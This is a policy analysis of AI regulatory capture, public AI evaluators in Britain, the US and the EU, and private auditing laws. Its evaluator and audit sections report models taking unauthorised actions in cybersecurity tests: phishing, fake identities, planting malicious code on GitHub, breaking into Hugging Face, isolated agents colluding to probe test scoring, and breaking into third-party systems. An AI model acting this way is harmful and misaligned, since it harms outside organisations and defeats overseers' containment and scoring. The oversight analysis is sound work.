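Campaign money may now matter more. Birhane and colleagues cite a New York Times report of August 2025 that Silicon Valley had pledged 200 million dollars to new political funds favourable to AI. The pledged money may not all be spent, and spending it wouldn't prove influence. But a legislator who has watched a fund attack a colleague over a safety bill may hesitate to sponsor another, and lobbying registers wouldn't record that hesitation.

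### Weak rules or expensive ones

Critics accuse AI companies of two nearly opposite kinds of capture. Corporate Europe Observatory, Birhane and colleagues, and most of the interviewed experts worry that companies weaken safety rules. Others worry that large companies welcome strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that legislators rushing to protect the public may expose it to this "more enduring danger". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* cites the risk of capture as an argument against a central government regulator.

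The second accusation has a sound economic basis. A law that costs every developer $5 million a year takes 5 percent of revenue from a company that earns $100 million and 0.05 percent from one that earns $10 billion. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company might want its existing practices written into law so that competitors would have to match them.

Companies can also use the accusation of regulatory capture to fight regulation they dislike. The forum post *Reverse regulatory capture* describes this tactic, and Wei and colleagues question whether some accusers, including Andreessen Horowitz, are sincere. The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it has an interest in calling safety rules a trick by large companies, but the claim could still be true.

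A company's position on exemptions should help show whether it wants protection from rivals or weak rules. A company seeking protection would try to extend costly duties to small developers, while one seeking weak rules would try to narrow the law or reduce its own duties. Private documents are better evidence of these aims than speeches. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. After a law takes effect, researchers could also check whether fewer new developers enter the market.

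The records from Europe and New York mostly fit the first accusation. In the EU, companies sought higher compute thresholds and a broad open-source exemption, and Meta opposed the Code outright. New York's fuller duties start at $500 million in revenue, so they do little to keep small newcomers out. One expert also doubted that the cost of compliance could deter anyone who can pay for a billion-dollar training run.

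Smaller companies lobby for weak rules too. Cédric O, a former French minister, joined the French start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the AI Act. His lobbying is consistent with the rules threatening small developers most, but also with Mistral merely wanting to avoid an expense. The argument that rules hurt small developers most would be stronger against a licensing requirement, such as the charters in the Sanders–Casar bill, because a newcomer could not start without official permission.

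### Whether the Code of Practice was captured

To meet Carpenter and Moss's test, critics must show that industry deliberately moved the Code away from the public interest. The Code suits this test because the AI Act supplies a standard that the Code's drafters did not write. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so anyone can ask whether each change to the Code made developers more or less likely to do so.

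The evidence of a shift away from that purpose is mixed. The clearest sign of one is the removal of whistleblower protection, since employees often learn of a risk before officials do. The loss is limited, because the Act separately extends the EU's general whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the Act. The end of adequacy assessments also suggests weaker oversight. The removal of the risk tiers suggests the opposite, and external evaluation remained.

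Companies wanted a weaker Code, and some apparently had private access to the text in the months when the last changes were made. But the published evidence doesn't connect a particular company's request to a particular deletion. Requests often fail, even when officials acknowledge them. Tran and colleagues describe research by Love on 854 American federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. The Commission also had its own reasons to weaken the Code, such as wanting to look friendly to innovation and avoid a quarrel with Washington.

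The test is therefore not met for the Code as a whole. If capture did occur, it was probably weak capture, since Torchio and Goodgeri still consider the final text an acceptable compromise and a first step towards safer AI. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, called the Code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", in a statement quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. "Stakeholders" may include the charities and academics who took part, so the statement is not necessarily an admission of capture, though critics could read it as one.

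If the Commission published each version it showed to companies between March and July 2025, with the dates of its meetings and the changes they requested, outsiders could see whether the whistleblower clause disappeared before or after a company asked to remove it.

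## Government bodies that test AI models

Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers propose how to test their own models, and the AI Office decides whether the proposal is good enough. Officials can judge a proposal much better if they can run some of the tests themselves. In 2026 three public bodies had staff for this kind of work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models but can't punish anyone. The American body, part of the Commerce Department, does similar work. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

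### Money, staff and powers

The UK institute has a much larger budget than its American counterpart. It has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to a Bloomberg opinion column that Mint carried in September 2026. The US centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The European staff numbers in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* come from a June 2026 parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner.

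| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | About £66 million a year (September 2026) | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years (July 2026) | €46.5 million (reported in 2025) |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff (September 2026) | Less than a third of the UK institute's staff (July 2026) | Over 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit (June 2026) |
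| Pay | Many took a pay cut to join (September 2026) | Companies pay much more (July 2026) | New jobs are contract posts (August 2026) |
| Unreleased models | Access if the developer agrees | Access if the developer agrees | The Act generally exempts testing before release |
| Legal powers over developers | None | None | Can demand documents and access, order a withdrawal and impose fines (since 2 August 2026) |
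| Publishing | Published an incident report in August 2026, but staff sign non-disclosure agreements | The administration stopped its assessments in June 2026 | The Commission decides |
| Who can dismiss the head | The government | The White House removed one in April 2026 | The Commission |

Reports of the funding gap between Britain and the United States differ mainly in how they count the loan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, includes half of it, which gives CAISI 15 million dollars for the year, and says the UK institute gets "almost six times" as much. An Associated Press story from November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), counts only the 10 million dollars and puts it at about one-eighth of the British budget. At 1.35 dollars to the pound, the British budget of £66 million is 89 million dollars, which is 5.9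 times 15 million and 8.9 times 10 million, so the two reports roughly agree.

The European figure is harder to compare because the AI Office also has duties unrelated to testing models. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared the figure with the UK institute's initial £100 million.

### A British evaluation in July 2026

The UK institute depends on developers for access to their models. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran cybersecurity tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tested Sol with the filters that normally block cyber activity switched off, which it could hardly have done without OpenAI's help. The models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to the *AI Round-Up* summary of the institute's report (Wright, 2026).

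Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It created fake identities, sent targeted phishing emails and tried to persuade a developer to approve the code. The institute's security team noticed the traffic leaving its network and contained the incident within about an hour. The institute published its report on 4 August, a week after the tests ended.

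Wright doesn't mention any change that Anthropic or OpenAI made because of these findings. The documents that developers publish with their models offer slightly better evidence of influence. Transformer reports that those for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the American one. A developer that lists a vulnerability has at least accepted that it is real, and may have fixed it. But the list doesn't show whether the developer would have delayed the release if it couldn't fix the problem.

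The July tests also show why an evaluator's budget matters. The models misbehaved in about 8 percent of runs. An evaluator who can afford only ten runs of a model that misbehaves that often has a 43 percent chance of seeing no misbehavior. With 50 runs, the chance falls below 2 percent. Even with 122 runs, the totals of 17 actions and two don't show whether Mythos 5 was more dangerous than Sol unless we know how many runs used each model.

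Testing a dangerous model can endanger outsiders, such as the developer who received the phishing emails. The institute disclosed this failure in its own containment, which suggests it has some freedom to publish. But according to the column in Mint, its staff are under strict non-disclosure agreements and voice their worries about new models only in private. Outsiders can't tell what the institute left out of its published work.

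### What voluntary access prevents

A developer that expects a bad result can give the UK institute access two days before a release, offer it an older version, or refuse access. The institute can't order the developer to delay the release or fix the problems the institute finds. If a new developer with a very capable model never signs an agreement, the institute may have to test the public version like any other customer.

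Dependence on access could also affect what the institute publishes. Laffont and Tirole's remedy for capture was to make influence expensive, but a developer can threaten to stop sharing models while spending almost nothing. It would not need to offer the institute's staff bribes or jobs, because the institute needs that access to do useful work. There is no public evidence that the institute has softened a finding for this reason, and its August report was unflattering to Anthropic. But a developer could make the threat implicitly, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

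The columnist in Mint concludes that Britain should give the institute more power. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, told her that the institute would be "a good candidate" to be one of several evaluators of frontier models. However, legal power could make companies less open. An engineer may be willing to show an unfinished model to a tester who can't fine her employer, but much less willing if her remarks could become evidence. Legislators could keep some of that openness by making access compulsory but leaving fines to a separate agency, which would have to request its own evidence.

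Even without legal powers, the institute has some influence through the rest of the British government. Transformer notes that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. An interim director appointed in September 2025 came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. These connections help the institute's findings reach people who can act on them. They would also make it easy for ministers to tell the institute what they want.

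### The US centre's record in 2026

The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency within the Commerce Department, and tests models under voluntary agreements. Its staff is small but well regarded. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led alignment work at OpenAI.

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer links the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was still also serving as acting director.

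In May the Commerce Department deleted details of the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website and gave no explanation. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. By August members of Congress were asking why. The Associated Press also reported in November that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Its sources for this were two unnamed former officials, so the claim is less certain than the changes of director.

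The government made major decisions about particular models without paying much attention to its own testers. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle between people with influence over the president, including the treasury secretary, the chief of staff, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

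None of this looks like a company capturing its regulator. Congress funds the centre, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to give it more money and support. Carpenter and Moss would want proof of industry action before calling this capture, and there is no public evidence that a developer asked for the halt to publication. The public has still lost the assessments, as it would have if a company had suppressed them.

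A legislature that protects an evaluator only from companies leaves it exposed to political control. Even if the law bans gifts, funds the evaluator entirely from taxes and bars it from hiring anyone with shares in a developer, a president could still dismiss the director in her first week. Burns's case suggests that political opponents can even exploit a safeguard against industry, because a director's earlier job gives them a respectable reason to remove him. Political control may also help companies, since a developer that can't influence the testers may find it easier to influence a presidential adviser who can overrule them.

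Some people argue that the centre's closer link to the White House could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. The dispute over Mythos partly supports them, since careful tests had little effect on a decision made elsewhere. But the White House has its own aims for AI. In October President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force that reports directly to him and his chief of staff. Its stated task is to ensure that the United States "continues to lead the World" in the technology (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). An official with that task might see an alarming test result mainly as a problem for American companies.

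### The AI Security and Innovation Act

In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, which would write the centre into law and provide 20 million dollars a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, believes the centre needs closer to 100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, telling colleagues that nobody yet knew the right figure, according to FedScoop. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a rule that stopped the committee from authorising more than 20 million.

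The bill also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and have more authority. The Commerce Department, which houses NIST, exists partly to promote economic growth, and that goal could conflict with telling the public that a profitable product is dangerous. Some legislators have considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, which has national security experience and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, or to the departments of State or War.

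Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects the bill to let the centre do "something similar to what they're really doing but maybe a little bit better". That seems right. Writing the centre into law would make it harder to abolish and might help it recruit. It wouldn't have kept Burns in his job unless the law also limited dismissals, and it wouldn't force developers to hand over their models.

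Two additions to the bill would address what happened in 2026 more directly. Congress could require the centre to publish each assessment within, say, 60 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and to send the full version to the relevant committees on the day the White House receives it. An administration that wanted to stop publication would then have to break the law or persuade Congress to change it. If the bill doesn't pass both chambers before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

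The same legislators drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million for the centre and have it license private auditors. They had not introduced it by July 2026.

### The EU's powers and the size of its team

The AI Office has legal authority that the other two lack. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers, in force since 2 August 2026, that the Office can use in sequence. It can demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, and in the most serious cases to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.

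The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would exceed 9 billion euros. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for withholding information or access, but *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian tportal report based on Politico, gives 3 percent for these breaches too, which matches Article 101 of the Act.

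Only a few dozen people oversee the most capable AI models for the EU. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in late July, and tportal counted 37 a few days later. Virkkunen had said in June that there were over 40. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute on 6 October, cites a New York Times figure of about 40. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported an "additional 38 people" on 31 July, but the number is so close to the size of the existing unit that it may refer to the same team. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the Act's compute threshold by June 2025, so the unit has roughly one official for each of those, not counting newer models.

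Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported in August that the safety and compliance units had 71 people in total and that the Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027. Many experts want much faster growth. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech report from September, describes an open letter in which eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for an increase from 36 people to 160 by 2030. This may be the same letter that SaferAI and other organisations sent shortly before 2 August. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes that letter as urging officials to use their powers "with confidence and resolve". The think tank Pour Demain had already recommended at least 160 people, as Christoph noted in May.

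Reaching 160 would take about 31 extra people a year for four years, on top of replacing those who leave. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse to lead it. He is an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. At least two members of the AI Office moved to the UK institute in 2025.

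#### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one group of requests, the office asked developers about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. It sent another group to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

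*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents, including how each company had since changed its practices. The British tests in July had left this question open. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer, but only if it recognises that the answer is misleading. Also in November, Pour Demain and others pointed out in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for example about compute and test results.

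The office has some help from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist the Commission appointed as Lead Scientific Adviser, and from a panel of 60 independent experts that supports enforcement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Officials can interview a company's staff, and employees can report breaches through a confidential whistleblower tool. An engineer's tip about where to look could save a small team months of testing.

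The Act also has a gap that more hiring would not close, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test. The evaluators in London can sometimes examine a model before release, by invitation, while the officials in Brussels have strong powers that mostly begin later.

Small teams may also rely too much on negotiated settlements. A developer under investigation can offer commitments to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. This is quicker than a dispute, but it lets the company write the first draft of its own duties, and an official who can't test whether a safeguard works has little basis for asking for a better one.

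The office is also not independent of politicians. The AI Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so the commissioners control how firmly it acts. They have reasons to hesitate. When the EU announced a fine of 890 million euros for Google under another law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened severe consequences. The New York Times found that the commissioners had not yet decided whether to tighten AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament, has complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

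### Hiring from the companies

The UK institute drew much of its expertise from the companies it tests. In less than three months it hired people with a combined 50 years of technical experience at frontier developers, according to Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. It has also hired from universities and safety organisations, so some of its staff have never worked for a developer. Those who took a pay cut showed some commitment to the work, though a few years at a public evaluator may also raise their later salary in industry.

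Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the US centre should attract people for "tours of duty". Short terms make it easier to recruit people who would not give up a career in industry. But a tester who expects to return to a developer in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with it. In a similar case, patent examiners were more generous to the firms that later hired them.

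The UK institute's known safeguard is the non-disclosure agreement, which mainly protects the companies' secrets. To protect the public, an evaluator needs other rules, such as keeping testers away from a former employer's models and making them sell any shares they hold in a developer. Shares will matter more if OpenAI and Anthropic complete the stock market listings they are preparing. Rules like these are much easier for a large team to follow. An evaluator with 12 cybersecurity specialists, four of them from OpenAI, could still assign eight people to an OpenAI model. A team of three with two former OpenAI employees would have only one person left to test the model and nobody to check her work.

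### Whether expertise keeps oversight effective

The US centre shows that expertise alone is not enough. Its staff could test frontier models, but officials elsewhere made the decisions and the administration kept the results from the public. The UK institute also has expertise but no power, though it has more money and can still publish.

The AI Office has power but not enough technical skill, mostly because it has too few staff. Virkkunen said most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds. It is still unclear whether 40 such people can oversee the whole industry, because by December 2026 they had held their powers for only four months. In late November, campaigners were still urging EU leaders to ensure that the office followed its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

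A body with British skill and European legal powers would plausibly work well, but three examples are too few to prove it. The three bodies differ in budget, legal powers, age and political leadership, and the companies they test are mostly American, so several explanations fit each body's record equally well. For example, the UK institute's findings may appear in developers' documents because its testers are better. The American centre's findings may be missing because it had less money, because developers chose not to list them, or because the administration didn't want them published.

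The 2026 record contains no clear case in which a public evaluator's tests contradicted a developer's own and forced the developer to change or delay a release. The US government delayed a model, but apparently not because of the centre's tests. The UK institute found real problems but could not require anyone to act on them.

Researchers would learn more from tracking one body over time than from comparing the British and EU bodies. If the EU's AI Office grows from 40 people to 160 under the same law, they could see whether it catches more false or mistaken claims, but only if they have a record from before the growth. The office could start that record now by publishing each year how many of the developers' test results it tried to reproduce, how many it could not reproduce, and what the developers did about those.

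## Private auditors of AI companies

A government that can't hire enough testers can leave some of the testing to private firms. In 2026 California and Illinois passed laws on private audits of AI developers, members of Congress proposed others, and several developers offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Most of these plans let the developer choose and pay its auditor. Factories in Gujarat also chose and paid their auditors, who badly understated pollution.

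### California's register of auditors

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The laws regulate the people who sell audits, but they don't require any company to have one.

From January 2029, auditors must register with the state before auditing a company's compliance with California's AI laws, according to Mondaq. A registered auditor may not review its own earlier work, or use anyone who was responsible for the audited matter at the company in the previous 12 months. Auditors also may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it, according to a digest of AB 1405 on CalMatters. Those who break the rules can lose their registration. The ban on job negotiations ends with the audit, which may be too soon, since patent examiners favoured firms that later hired them.

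SB 813 adds a voluntary upper tier of independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state recognises as expert enough to assess AI risks. Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), such a body may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result. This prevents a company from openly paying for a favourable result, but the auditor can still hope that the company will hire it again next year.

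SB 813 doesn't give auditors a right of access, so what they can see depends on their contracts. An independent verification organisation must report to the state each year on its methods and funding, but it needn't disclose its findings about individual companies. AB 1405 requires audit reports to include remedies for any faults found, but SB 813 creates no liability for merely failing to meet a standard.

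The laws also define an audit narrowly. An earlier version of SB 813 described a check of whether an AI model meets the minimum safety and security requirements of state law. The final version describes a check of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply. If a developer had a procedure for testing whether each model can help with biological weapons, an auditor could confirm that staff followed it without asking whether the tests were hard enough to find anything.

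California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed nine days after the laws, sped up their introduction. Officials must publish the criteria for independent verification organisations by May 2027 and set up the register by December 2027. The order also asked for advice on requiring large developers to host these organisations on their premises.

### What a California audit is worth in court

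If someone sues a developer over harm done by its model, the developer's audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq calls the meaning of this phrase unclear, but says courts may count the audit in the company's favour.

The first AI version of the bill would have made a certificate from a private body a defence to liability for injury or property damage. Legislators then reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could try to disprove, and later dropped the presumption too.

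Suppose a developer faces a $200 million claim and has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is $100 million. A certificate that defeated the claim would save it that $100 million. If an audit under the final law lowers the chance of losing to 40 percent, the expected loss falls by $20 million. An audit that costs $3 million is still worth buying, but the developer has much less reason to look for an auditor who will approve anything. A judge or jury can also give little weight to a superficial audit.

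The bill also became stricter about certifiers' independence from the industry. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*, an organisation applying to certify AI models under the earlier version would have audited its own independence. A state agency now sets the criteria.

In July 2026 the bill still included a seven-member state commission to write safety standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have enough expertise for every use of AI. Under the final law, there is no commission, and an existing agency does a smaller version of the job, helped by working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The objection about expertise was reasonable, so the change is weak evidence of capture.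 Including competitors also resembles Wagner's idea of having companies expose the padding in each other's evidence.

### The audits Illinois requires from 2028

Illinois went further by making audits compulsory. SB 315 requires every developer above its compute and revenue thresholds to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work. Its report must describe any significant breach of the act, assess the company's internal controls and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can read the report, and the developer publishes a high-level summary on its website.

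The attorney general can therefore learn of a breach from the audit and seek a penalty. But much of the auditor's job is to check whether the developer followed a safety framework that it wrote for itself. The auditor can report a developer that promised two days of testing and stopped after one, but a developer that promised only one day complies by testing for one day, even if the auditor thinks a week was necessary.

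OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. They may welcome outside checks, or they may have expected these checks to be easy to pass. In California, by contrast, legislators removed audit requirements from SB 53 and from SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, before passing the bills. Trade associations had argued that the market for AI audits was "virtually non-existent" and lacked professional standards. This objection had some merit, but few firms will train auditors before a law creates demand for audits. California's register should make the objection harder to repeat.

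Virginia is at an earlier stage. Under a new law, a legislative commission is to recommend how the state should license auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### Proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would require large developers to hire a licensed auditor twice a year and give it prompt access to staff, records and unredacted documents. Unlike the Illinois audit, this one would cover whether the developer's framework was adequate, as well as whether the developer followed it. The federal testing centre would license the auditors, review their results and refer problems to the attorney general. The centre would publish only aggregate findings, so readers might not learn which company had failed.

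If the centre licensed private auditors, it would expose them to the political pressure it faced in 2026, because a president could influence which firms received a licence.

The same two representatives sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which would place outside evaluators inside frontier developers. OpenAI supports it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). In late November, the outlet's list of questions to watch in the debate over the next Congress still included who would license the auditors and who would pay them.

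### The White House accord and the embedding pledges

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company could ignore a damaging report, and would risk embarrassment only if somebody made it public.

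Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to accepting embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. A company can withdraw such a pledge, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause development.

The regulation that Anthropic proposed in June gives a better idea of the terms a developer might accept. The developer would engage the evaluator, give it the full version of the latest risk report and access to the developer's most capable models, and provide reasonable answers to its questions. The evaluator would have to publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims. It could also publish its concerns, including any about how the developer had treated it, as long as it did not reveal trade secrets or national security information.

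These publication terms are unusually generous. If the evaluator could also describe what the company had refused to show it, the company would find it harder to limit access quietly. The proposal bars evaluators with a financial interest in the developer, but only suggests government or pooled funding as one way to keep them independent.

An embedded evaluator can examine a model during training and while only employees are using it, unlike an auditor who arrives just before a release. She will also hear about problems that never appear in a report. But an evaluator who works alongside the engineers for a year may come to see things their way, as bank supervisors seem to have done with bankers. Rotating evaluators regularly would reduce this risk.

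### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

METR's report of 26 August 2026 on the Hugging Face break-in shows what outsiders can learn when they have access. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

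Nobody could have worked this out from Hugging Face's information alone. METR studied the agents' reasoning and their messages to each other, presumably using records from OpenAI. OpenAI published its own account the same day, so readers could compare it with an outside report.

The investigation was also limited. METR called it "brief", and it began only after the harm was done. Its conclusion about motive depends partly on what the agents wrote about their own reasoning, which may not reliably show why they acted. No American law required OpenAI to let METR investigate, and OpenAI could refuse next time.

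METR's staff acknowledge the effect of this dependence. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that they can keep working with them, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. The remark doesn't show that METR softened this report, which did not flatter OpenAI. But even a non-profit that sells no product feels this pressure, and a firm that needs the fee would probably feel it more.

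### The Irregular tests

Outside testers can also cause harm. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests run by the contractor Irregular. The incidents went back to April, and malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems.

A developer might assume that its contractor has sealed off the test, while the contractor assumes that the developer is watching the model. A law could prevent this by making one of them responsible for containment. It could also require both to report an escape, since the contractor would otherwise have a commercial reason to keep quiet about its own mistake, and the developer might prefer not to publicise what its model had done.

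SB 813 partly addresses the problem by requiring that the procedures for suspending or removing an independent verification organisation take account of "lapses in cybersecurity". But the state can consider only the lapses it learns about, and the executive order says that AI agents had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months.

### Levels of assurance

One firm could read a company's documents, another could spend months testing its models, and both could call their work an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

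At level 1, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a starting point for all frontier AI. At level 2, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. The paper calls for the leading developers to reach this level soon. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

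Levels 3 and 4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026. Unless that changes by 2028, an Illinois auditor could report that a company had complied even though the auditor could not rule out careful deception. A summary that left out this limit could give the public too much confidence.

For higher levels, Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to a model's internal workings and training process, and to the company's staff, governance records and records of how it allocates computing power. Auditors could inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The computing records would also help them check whether a developer had reported every large training run.

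They also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release, but a new model or a change to its safeguards can make a test result out of date within days.

Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI systems, so they could benefit from a larger market for audits. But many of the proposals would constrain auditors, which makes the paper look less self-interested. It proposes a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the American board that supervises the auditors of listed companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation under government-approved standards.

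### Who assigns the auditor

A developer that chooses its own auditor can avoid unwelcome findings even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five firms are available, and each has an 80 percent chance of finding a particular flaw. A firm picked by lottery misses it 20 percent of the time. If the developer can consult all five and hire the one least worried about its model, it can get an auditor that missed the flaw unless all five find it. If the firms' judgements are independent, all five find it about 33 percent of the time (0.8^5), so the flaw escapes the audit about 67 percent of the time.

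The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal body to end this kind of shopping. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors, fund them through industry fees and assign them to audits as a neutral intermediary. This proposal comes closest to the system that worked in Gujarat.

The proposal's main weakness is that companies could choose whether to pay the fees. A developer that expected a bad result could stay out, so most participants would be companies with little to hide. Congress could solve this by making participation compulsory above a threshold. The federation prefers private auditors partly because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less independent. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body, so political appointees might be able to influence the assignments.

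California may try something similar. A state report of 16 November recommends licensing auditors and considering whether officials should assign them, according to CalMatters. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that regulators would receive the auditors' unredacted findings. Companies would still pay the auditors' fees, plus a surcharge to fund a public computing service. If the surcharge rises with the fee, it will add more to the price of a thorough audit than to that of a superficial one. A flat charge on each developer would avoid this.

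| Arrangement | Random assignment | Central payment | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No, the company chooses | No, the company pays | No, but the state can investigate auditors |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, the developer chooses | No, the developer pays | No, but officials can read the full report |
| Great American AI Act draft | No, the developer hires a licensed auditor | No | The federal centre reviews results |
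| Anthropic's June proposal | No, the developer engages the evaluator | Suggested as an option | No |
| California's November report | State assignment under consideration | No, companies pay fees | Regulators receive unredacted findings |
| Federation of American Scientists | Neutral assignment, not necessarily by lottery | Yes, from opt-in fees | Government oversight of auditors |

The White House accord has none of the three features in a form that could bind a company. The other plans are weakest on re-checks. Reading an auditor's report can reveal a missing test or a strange conclusion, but it can't replace repeating some of the tests, as engineers did in Gujarat. Repeating tests on an AI model would require access to the same version, so the law would have to make developers keep a copy.

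A lottery also needs enough qualified firms. If only three firms could test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, and two were excluded because they had recently advised its developer, the third would be the only candidate.

### Whether competition makes auditors lenient

Private auditors can be quicker and better paid than officials. They can charge developers enough to match industry salaries, without waiting for a legislature to approve a budget. They can also specialise, so that one firm tests for cyberattacks and another checks how a company protects its model weights. It is also harder for a president to silence several firms than to dismiss one director, at least if the firms' licences are protected from political interference.

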